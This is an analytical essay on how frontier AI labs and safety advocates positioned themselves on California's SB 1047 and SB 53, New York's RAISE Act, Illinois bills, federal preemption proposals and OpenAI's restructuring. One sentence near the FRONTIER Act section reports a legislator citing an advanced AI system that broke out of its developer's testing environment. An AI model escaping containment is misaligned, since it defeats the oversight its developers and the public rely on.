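In its first letter, dated 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill if the legislature made all of Anthropic's proposed amendments, and might support it if the legislature made only some. Anthropic mainly asked for the bill to move from enforcement before harm to what it called deterrence. Each company would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what went into it. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability.

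Comparing the letter with the final text shows how far the company got its way.

| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Consider the quality of a company's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though the bill still created a Board of Frontier Models |
| Remove the section on uniform pricing of computing power and AI models | Adopted |
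| Limit enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly adopted: narrower fines, but courts could still stop any violation |
| Remove the duty on cloud providers to check customers' identities | Rejected |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees, and to false statements or breaches of the protocol | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Rejected: still 72 hours |

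The company described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own proposal. That description fits this list better than Lovely's view that the company got most of what it wanted, although the changes to enforcement mattered more than the others.

On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. He described what the company liked about the bill and what still worried it, including the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. The letter was favourable, but it was not a formal endorsement, and Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Alexander and some others have nonetheless written that Anthropic supported SB 1047 in the end.

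Anthropic's position also complicates Lovely's claim that no firm wants more liability. The company made shared liability the core of its proposed alternative, and Amodei later listed the liability provisions among the bill's main benefits. Anthropic may have believed it would rarely be at fault, or it may have preferred facing a lawsuit after a catastrophe to following a regulator's instructions beforehand. Either way, at least one frontier lab was willing to accept liability in exchange for more freedom in its safety work.

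A critic could see a commercial motive here. Anthropic already had a safety policy similar to the one the bill would require, and Amodei complained that some companies had not adopted any while others had been vague about theirs. The law would have placed a burden on those rivals that Anthropic already carried. Amodei also acknowledged that the bill would affect large labs, including his own, and largely exempt smaller companies. But if Anthropic mainly wanted to burden its rivals, it is odd that it asked the state not to dictate what a protocol contained, since that would have made the law easy for them to comply with. In its July letter, Anthropic even said that sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril".

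Elon Musk, who owns the frontier lab xAI, supported the bill more clearly by publicly endorsing it. xAI's safety adviser was Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors. Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's decision. Hendrycks had given away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest. The bill offered Musk no obvious advantage, since xAI would have faced the same duties as OpenAI once it trained a model above the thresholds, and he had worried about AI risk for years. Still, the link between Hendrycks and xAI is the closest thing to direct coordination between an advocate and a lab in the history of SB 1047.

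### Google, Meta and the lobbying groups

Google, Meta and IBM raised objections before the August amendments. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a legislative analysis that listed Google as opposed unless the bill changed, IBM as fully opposed and Meta as having "concerns". Google said in a letter quoted by CalMatters that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI.

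In a five-page letter in June, Meta's privacy and policy executive, Rob Sherman, wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman also argued that developers would be liable for situations they weren't equipped to prevent. He said this would discourage companies from releasing open-source models and could leave only a handful of models on the market, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Meta had its own reason to worry, because it gave away its Llama models for others to modify. In August its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that the company shared Wiener's goals but that the bill was "really hard" to fix by editing.

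Microsoft's position is harder to establish. CalMatters reports that Microsoft, like Google and Meta, sent lawmakers a lengthy letter, and that the technology giants had said little about whistleblower protection. Transformer found that Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were either lobbying against the bill themselves or belonged to trade groups that were. Transformer acknowledges that belonging to a trade group doesn't prove that a company agreed with its position. Anthropic, for example, was negotiating for a version of the bill it could support.

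The trade groups were less restrained than the companies. In its *Floor Alert*, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) compared the bill to holding an engine maker "automatically liable" for any dangerous car later built around its engine. This misdescribes the final bill, under which liability depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The Chamber made a better point about uncertainty when it asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it couldn't rule out a future criminal misusing it.

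In a joint letter, NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups argued that the state should punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating its development. They called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical". The signatories included the R Street Institute, which had warned that safety rules could serve large companies' interests, and the Chamber of Progress, one of the groups on Transformer's list.

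Several of these groups kept campaigning after the legislature had approved the final text, when they could no longer have been bargaining over the wording. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent the software and consumer electronics industries, told Newsom that the bill would lead innovators to consider doing business elsewhere. They wanted a federal institute to develop safety standards. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked him to veto the bill and said there was "no fixing this bill".

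Investors led the most visible campaign. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their legislators. According to Transformer, the firm and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies and described the bill as a ploy by the market leaders to protect their position. Both owned stakes in OpenAI, one of the supposed beneficiaries.

### Would smaller developers have suffered more?

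The argument that SB 1047 could have strengthened some large labs, even if they hadn't wanted the bill, was a better one for opponents than the claim that the labs had designed it to protect themselves.

Most start-ups would never have spent $100 million on training a model, so SB 1047 would not have regulated them directly. But many depend on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. Once a developer has published such a model, it can't supervise every modified copy or take the copies back. The bill would still have required the developer to take reasonable care that versions fine-tuned for less than $10 million would not cause critical harm. A company selling access to a model on its own servers could have met this duty more easily, because it can monitor users and cut them off.

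A cautious developer might therefore have stopped publishing its most powerful models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that this would have hurt start-ups that couldn't afford to train their own, because they would have had to buy access from companies with closed models, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told CalMatters that if the bill passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year.

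Some critics of the bill had no frontier model to protect. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) said that a few large companies were already coming to dominate AI and that the bill would add to this trend. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and has long campaigned against the dominance of big technology companies. It had also written to Wiener with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and EleutherAI, an open-source research group. Their letter (Mozilla, 2024) discussed the bill's possible benefits as well as its risks, so it is hard to dismiss them as opponents of all regulation.

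The bill limited developers' legal risk. A developer would not have been responsible if its model hadn't materially contributed to the harm, and it would have had no duty to shut down copies outside its control. Reasonable care would also have depended on which precautions were practical. Supporters could fairly add that a model able to help someone cause mass casualties may be too dangerous to publish. But nobody knew how courts would apply the reasonable care standard, and a company giving away a model would earn little revenue from it to justify even a small risk of an enormous lawsuit.

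If this argument is right, the bill would have hurt Meta, a frontier lab, and helped its closed rivals. The argument is a serious objection to the bill but much weaker as evidence of an alliance, because OpenAI and Google, two of the companies most likely to benefit, lobbied against the bill.

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate approved the amended text by 29 to 9 the next day, according to the office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Senate votes against the bill had risen from one to nine since May, even though the bill had become weaker. The campaign against it had not won over the legislature, but it may have persuaded some senators.

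Polls also favoured the bill, though each side's early polls were of limited use because their wording affected the answers. Astral Codex Ten reports that opponents published a poll with a heavily slanted description of the bill. Supporters then arranged a poll with wording both sides had agreed on, and Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. That poll is the best available measure of public opinion on the bill, although most respondents probably knew nothing about it beyond the question's description.

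Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He opened his veto message (Office of the Governor, 2024) by praising California's AI industry, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main stated objection was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also worried about curtailing innovation.

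Alexander did not believe Newsom's explanation. He pointed out that opponents had wanted assurances that the bill would leave small developers alone, and he doubted that anyone wanted to reject it for regulating too few models. He slightly overstated this, since the California Chamber of Commerce had also complained that a test based on computing costs would leave cheaper but dangerous models unchecked. But the Chamber did not ask the state to regulate small developers, and most opponents thought the bill went too far, so Newsom's reason for vetoing it is still awkward.

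Alexander suspected that wealthy investors had more to do with the veto. He named Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. He noted that Newsom's new panel of AI advisers included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had campaigned against the bill and whose start-up was backed by Andreessen Horowitz. These connections show that opponents had access to the governor, but not that they changed his mind.

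### Was there an alliance over SB 1047?

This record is very hard to reconcile with a coordinated alliance. Safety advocates helped write the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta fought it. OpenAI opposed it after Wiener had weakened the text, and did not ask for further changes.

The AI industry did not broadly support SB 1047, though Musk endorsed it and Anthropic's letter to Newsom came close to an endorsement. Musk's AI company and Anthropic would both have had to obey the law, and neither stood to gain much over OpenAI from its terms.

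A partial alliance is the only one of the three claims that remains plausible after SB 1047, and the evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic had unusual influence over the text, and the final bill resembled the company's existing safety practices. But Anthropic used much of that influence to reduce the state's powers, and it tried to narrow the whistleblower protections that Saunders and Kokotajlo considered essential. It then stopped short of asking Newsom to sign the bill. When Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next AI bill, SB 53, in 2025, it said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier effort. That description fits a bill Anthropic had managed to improve better than one it had planned with the sponsors.

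## Did the labs and the advocates agree on any later law?

Within two years of the veto, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported state laws on catastrophic AI risk that safety advocates also wanted. Those laws required much less of the companies than SB 1047 would have. Meanwhile, most of the industry was pressing Congress to override state AI laws altogether.

### What SB 53 left out

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a panel of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, how California should regulate frontier AI. In its final report, in June 2025, the panel favoured disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Scott Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around those ideas, and Encode was again a sponsor. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

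SB 53 keeps SB 1047's computing threshold, but its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

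The largest omission from SB 53 was a duty of reasonable care that the state could sue a developer for breaching. A lab that publishes a weak framework and follows it has complied with the law even if a disaster results, although victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law. Wiener also left out the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. He removed an audit requirement shortly before the final votes.

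The result closely resembled the disclosure rules Anthropic had proposed in 2024, but without the shared liability that went with them. The legislature also granted much of what it had refused the company in SB 1047: 15 days to report an incident, and narrower whistleblower protection, covering only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents.

### Where each lab stood on SB 53

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, before the final votes. It argued that the leading labs already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that without a law, competition might tempt them to cut back. A Baptist or a bootlegger could equally make this argument, since the law would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

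The burden on those rivals turned out to be small. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a lawyer who works on AI safety observes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. If Anthropic backed the law to impose its own costs on competitors, the law was poorly suited to that purpose.

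OpenAI's position on SB 53 is disputed. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom, without naming the bill, and asked California to harmonise its rules with other standards by treating a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Jason Kwon later said that the company had not opposed the bill, only commented on harmonisation. Some people who follow the labs' lobbying counted the letter as opposition.

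Kwon's account is accurate in a narrow sense, because OpenAI did not ask Newsom for a veto, although it had in effect done so a year earlier. But OpenAI had already signed the European code, so the exemption it wanted would have relieved it of most separate duties to California, and the law would have changed little for it. OpenAI was also subpoenaing some of the bill's supporters at about this time, in a lawsuit over its restructuring.

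Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction, with room for improvement, but only after the legislature had passed it. Trade groups, including the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, remained critical. Of the three labs, only Anthropic publicly supported the bill while its sponsors still needed votes.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill, and an industry super PAC later spent heavily to keep Bores out of Congress. The bill was tougher than SB 53. It would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was close to the central rule of SB 1047.

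This time Anthropic was among the critics. Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, complained that some definitions were too broad and that fines of millions of dollars for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. Gounardes rejected the criticism because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, also opposed the bill.

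After months of industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing much of the bill's text with language modelled on SB 53. She and the legislature reached a deal in December under which she signed the original bill and legislators promised to pass her changes in the new year.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
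| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban; developers must disclose how they manage the risk |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Oversight | Attorney General | Attorney General, plus a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

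The sponsors lost the release ban, and the maximum fines were cut by 90%, but they kept a reporting deadline much shorter than California's and gained an office with some power to write rules. Bores presented the deal as a victory over people who had tried to wipe out the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law and asked for federal legislation.

Clark's criticism counts against the theory of a partial alliance. If Anthropic and the advocates had been planning state laws together, Anthropic probably would not have publicly attacked a bill that the advocates were celebrating. Anthropic supported the New York law only after Hochul had brought it close to the California law that the company already accepted.

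### Illinois and the question of liability

In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused more than $1 billion of property damage, even if a model helped somebody build a nuclear or biological weapon. A developer would have lost this protection only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The bill would also have required developers to have a public safety plan, but it had no means of enforcing that requirement.

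Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whether or not they are at fault, so SB 3444 set the bar very low. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

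OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill whose main effect would have been to remove liability for catastrophes. That support makes Lovely's explanation, that the labs opposed SB 1047 in 2024 because of liability, considerably more likely in OpenAI's case, though it doesn't prove what its executives were thinking two years earlier.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", although the bill's shield would have protected Anthropic too. But the company gave up little by opposing it, since the experts Munis consulted thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

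Anthropic's preference for SB 3261 gives more grounds for suspecting self-interest. The bill would have required public safety plans and incident reports, and made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Because Anthropic requires users of its chatbot to be adults, the new liability would probably have fallen harder on companies with many teenage users, such as OpenAI and Meta.

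The Daily Herald reports that the two labs then both supported a third bill, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which passed the Illinois House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, all Republican. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, surrounded by lawmakers and advocates, according to Dougherty (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes its definitions and thresholds as close to those of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

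Illinois also added a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in any state. Audits had been in SB 1047 but were dropped from SB 53, so the labs and the advocates weren't simply agreeing on ever weaker texts. The audits may not burden the companies much, though. Bullock points out that each lab will choose and pay its own auditor, which rewards auditors for causing as little trouble as possible, and that the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write rules against this.

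### The fight over preemption

While states were passing these laws, the main dispute in Washington was whether states should be allowed to pass them. A federal law that preempts state laws can set national rules in their place or leave no rules at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, with almost no national rules in their place.

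Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the moratorium, and OpenAI also favoured preemption. Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times, arguing that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group headed by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, was among the main safety groups opposing the moratorium. The group said a ban on state safeguards without significant federal rules first would be "a giveaway to Big Tech".

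The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Alliance for the Future, a group that favoured preemption, replied in *After Reconciliation* that the text would have preserved states' general laws on safety, privacy and child welfare. This described the exemption fairly but didn't answer the advocates' objection. SB 53 is not a general law, and a moratorium would have blocked it without putting anything in its place.

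Supporters tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time by adding it to the annual defence bill, but failed. President Trump had called for "one Federal Standard" in November 2025. A month later he issued an executive order aimed at a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In it, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them.

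In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework under which states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", Biometric Update reports. States would have kept their general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers. Americans for Responsible Innovation rejected this framework too. It objected especially to the White House's request that Congress avoid creating "open-ended" liability for harm to children.

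Americans for Responsible Innovation did not oppose every form of preemption. During the 2025 fight, it quoted Carson as saying that there was room to debate overriding "a targeted set of state AI laws" if federal legislation came with it. The two sides disagreed partly about what federal legislation should accompany preemption, so a serious federal offer would test how far apart they were.

### Parallel support or a compromise between opponents?

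The labs and the advocates may have agreed on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 because each side separately supported them, or because they fought and settled on terms that neither liked much. A company's statement of support would sound the same either way. Its response to a proposal to abolish the law should be more informative, because a company should defend a law it wanted and welcome the end of one it had merely settled for.

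By this test, "parallel support" describes Anthropic reasonably well. It endorsed SB 53 while the outcome was uncertain, and it opposed the moratorium that would have blocked such laws. "Compromise" better describes Google, Meta and OpenAI. They favoured preemption in the same year that California and New York were writing their laws, and any praise they gave those laws came mostly after legislators had made the main concessions.

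OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits is harder to classify, since it endorsed SB 315 before the bill became law. Perhaps its views had changed. But nearly identical rules in three states also cost less to comply with than three different sets, and OpenAI told Fortune it hoped the state laws would "inform a national framework". A company that expects federal rules eventually has good reason to help shape the state laws they might be based on.

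Neither reading gives much support to Andreessen's prediction of a cartel protected from start-ups. The main duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so a newcomer can train a frontier model, sell access to it and grow into a large business before most of the rules apply.

### The Great American AI Act

The serious federal offer came on 4 June 2026, when two members of Congress published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a text circulated for comment before a bill is introduced. They were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had favoured more oversight of AI. The two sponsors argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the United States was going to govern AI, and that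 the remaining question was whether it would build a clear national framework to do so.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page draft. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours. Twice a year, a federally licensed independent organisation would have checked their compliance and judged whether their precautions were adequate. Violations could have cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

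The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, a permanent legal basis for the first time, but its powers would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. It would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. In return, it would have overridden for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

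If labs and safety advocates had a coordinated alliance, they should have wanted this kind of bargain. The companies would have received the preemption they had sought for over a year, and the advocates would have received binding national rules, outside inspections and a funded testing centre.

Instead, each side attacked the part of the draft that the other wanted. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said this didn't justify overriding the states. NetChoice, the trade association that had opposed SB 1047, supported the effort in general but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to sharing companies' data. NetChoice does not speak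 for every lab, so its reaction is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic thought of the draft.

In addition to its press release, ARI had begun an advertising campaign in Massachusetts a few days before the draft appeared, according to Roll Call. The ads urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Trahan was the only Democrat leading the effort, and Obernolte had spent months winning her support. Publicly attacking her in her home state risked alienating someone whose help the advocates would need for any federal safety law. The campaign would have made no sense as a performance on the labs' behalf, because the labs stood to lose the preemption they had asked for.

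The episode provides less evidence about a partial alliance. ARI has ties to Public First, the political network that Anthropic funds, and Anthropic had opposed the 2025 moratorium. ARI's rejection of the draft put it at odds with the companies that wanted preemption most, but not obviously with Anthropic.

### Were the safety groups wrong to reject it?

Anton Leicht admits in *The Flood* that he liked the draft, and argues that its safety gains were "unmistakably" real. It would have enacted a federal version of the most ambitious state laws, made them easier to enforce and strengthened CAISI. He accepts that a safety group could reasonably have hesitated over the concessions, but objects that the leading groups opposed the draft without hesitation. By his account, ARI's advertisements omitted the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one ended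 on a candlelight vigil for dead children.

He attributes this to two decisions. The groups judged that growing public concern and new state laws would force Congress to offer better terms later. They had also defeated the 2025 moratorium as part of a very broad coalition with child safety groups, labour unions and populists of the left and right. Most of those partners would never trade state laws for federal rules on catastrophic risk alone, so ARI could not have accepted the bargain without abandoning them.

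Leicht doubts that the draft would have passed in any case. He worries instead that other politicians may conclude that anyone proposing an unorthodox deal on AI safety will "catch" a scolding and a hostile advertisement. By his account, the advocates' closest political partners in 2026 were people who generally distrusted the AI companies.

Bullock makes the best case against accepting the draft. He judged that it would do more harm than good as written because of its preemption clause, though he admired most of it and called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. The draft would have let federal agencies, which have far more expertise and money than any state, set minimum standards for safety frameworks and rules for licensing auditors.

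His argument depends on the meaning of "specifically regulating". No existing federal preemption law uses that phrase, so nobody could be sure how courts would interpret it. In similar cases, courts have looked at what a state law does rather than how the state labels it. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state rule on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

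Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and a California law on disclosing training data. He was more worried about laws that didn't exist yet. States had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and three years of preemption would have stopped them from responding to more dangerous models from 2027 through 2029.

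This is a strong reply to the claim that the groups should have accepted the draft, but a weaker defence of how they fought it. Bullock himself warned against rejecting the approach out of hand. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to a new model, Fable 5, and he thought the government would keep improvising like this without legislation. He also predicted that an overwhelming majority of the safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if the sponsors narrowed preemption to the state laws on catastrophic risk.

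### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan soon tested that prediction by introducing a shorter bill, drawn from the wider draft, on 23 July 2026. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), changed the terms of the bargain in both directions.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| State rules it would override | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | New duties on developers concerning disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
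| State laws protecting children | Some might fall | Expressly preserved |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Threshold for the main disclosure duties | Over $500 million in revenue in a year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years |

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed, with penalties of up to $10 million for each day a company disobeyed. This power is much stronger than any in the state laws. In return, the labs would be protected from a repeat of the improvised action against Fable 5, because the bill would make this procedure the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a model on those grounds.

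The narrower preemption softened the opposition of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) but did not win its support. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson was pleased that the sponsors had addressed some of the critics' concerns. He objected that preemption would now be permanent, and that it would begin at once although the market for independent inspectors would take years to build. He was also unhappy that labs would be the first to decide whether a dangerous model's benefits justified its release, and the group complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

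The text partly supports his point about timing. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, while the preemption clause has no delayed start. But the clause bars states only from imposing "new substantive obligations" and doesn't define "new", so a court might decide that the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois can stay in force.

The revision also bears on Leicht's quarrel with the safety groups. Seven weeks after the groups rejected the draft, its sponsors returned with narrower preemption and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, roughly the outcome the groups had gambled on. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with helping to improve the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A recent incident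 also helped. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

The FRONTIER Act offered better terms, but according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it was still waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working that month on their own draft, which would also override state AI laws. In exchange, the draft offered a federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies, the kind of obligation that Wiener had given up to get SB 53 passed.

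## Why did advocates and former staff fight OpenAI's restructuring?

Safety advocates also fought OpenAI over who should control the company. In April 2025 Encode, a sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53, joined former OpenAI employees and many academics in asking two state attorneys general to stop a corporate restructuring. Stopping it would not have kept any start-ups out of the market, so the dispute is weak evidence about whether OpenAI wanted protective regulation. It is better evidence about whether the advocates trusted the company.

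### A charity in control of a business

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to the critics' open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), the founders feared that Google would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The nonprofit raised $130.5 million from donors, and its legal purpose was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

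That was far too little. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, points out that GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. In 2019 the nonprofit's board created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and kept control of it. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their returns. Those returns were capped, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

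In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, but almost all of OpenAI's employees took his side and he soon returned. Investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control after this episode, according to Garrison Lovely's article *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* in Obsolete.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which would "run and control" the business. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, directors of such a corporation must balance its stated public benefit against the interests of shareholders and others affected by its conduct. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its money on health care, education and science. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure the full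 $40 billion of a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

### The argument of the open letter

The critics published their letter to Bonta and to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, on 23 April 2025. They first argued that OpenAI's nonprofit exists to make AGI go well for humanity, and that building AGI is only one way to do that. They quoted Brockman, who had said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If they were right, OpenAI could not justify the plan just by showing that it would help the company compete.

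Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose is beyond the charity's legal powers. The signatories thought that giving up control of a leading AI company was such a threat, and that no sale price could make up for it. They compared it to a hypothetical nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work.

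Finally, they argued that the restructuring would make OpenAI's mission harder to enforce. OpenAI is supposed to benefit all of humanity, but humanity can't easily sue, so the attorneys general act on its behalf. But attorneys general supervise charities, not ordinary companies. Once a public benefit corporation was in charge, only its shareholders could sue the directors for neglecting the mission, and they would have a financial reason not to. Lovely reports that legal scholars could not find a case in which a Delaware public benefit corporation had been held liable on those grounds.

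The letter listed six safeguards and what the plan would do to each.

| Safeguard in the 2019 structure | Under the December 2024 plan |
|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Lost |
| Leaders have a legal duty to the purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Lost |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Reportedly lost |
| A majority of the board is independent | Unknown |
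| AGI, once built, belongs to the nonprofit | Lost by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it instead | Unknown |

The first two losses followed from the law on public benefit corporations. The rest of the table relied on press reports and on what OpenAI had not yet said, so the plan might have turned out less drastic than critics feared.

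Altman's own testimony also supported their case. At the 2023 Senate hearing where he proposed licences for AI, he testified that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission, and he named most of these safeguards. The signatories wanted to know what had changed in the following sixteen months.

OpenAI said publicly that it was restructuring because investors wanted a simpler capital structure. Critics replied that this might justify removing the profit caps, which investors found unfamiliar, but not the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's next move supported their argument. In May the company dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, and SoftBank's finance chief said that for his company "nothing has really changed".

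The claim that no price could compensate for control is more debatable. Control of a lab that has run out of money and fallen behind is worth much less than control of a leading one, and a court might have left that judgement to the directors.

### Three groups of critics

Goldman counted nine former employees among the letter's signatories, but the letter gives dates of employment at OpenAI for ten. Goldman's list omits Page Hedley, the first signatory, who worked there in 2017 and 2018. The ten also include Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2024 letter attacking OpenAI's stance on SB 1047.

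The other signatories were a broader group than the usual campaigners on AI risk. They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz; law professors from Harvard, Columbia and UCLA; and a Catholic social justice lobby.

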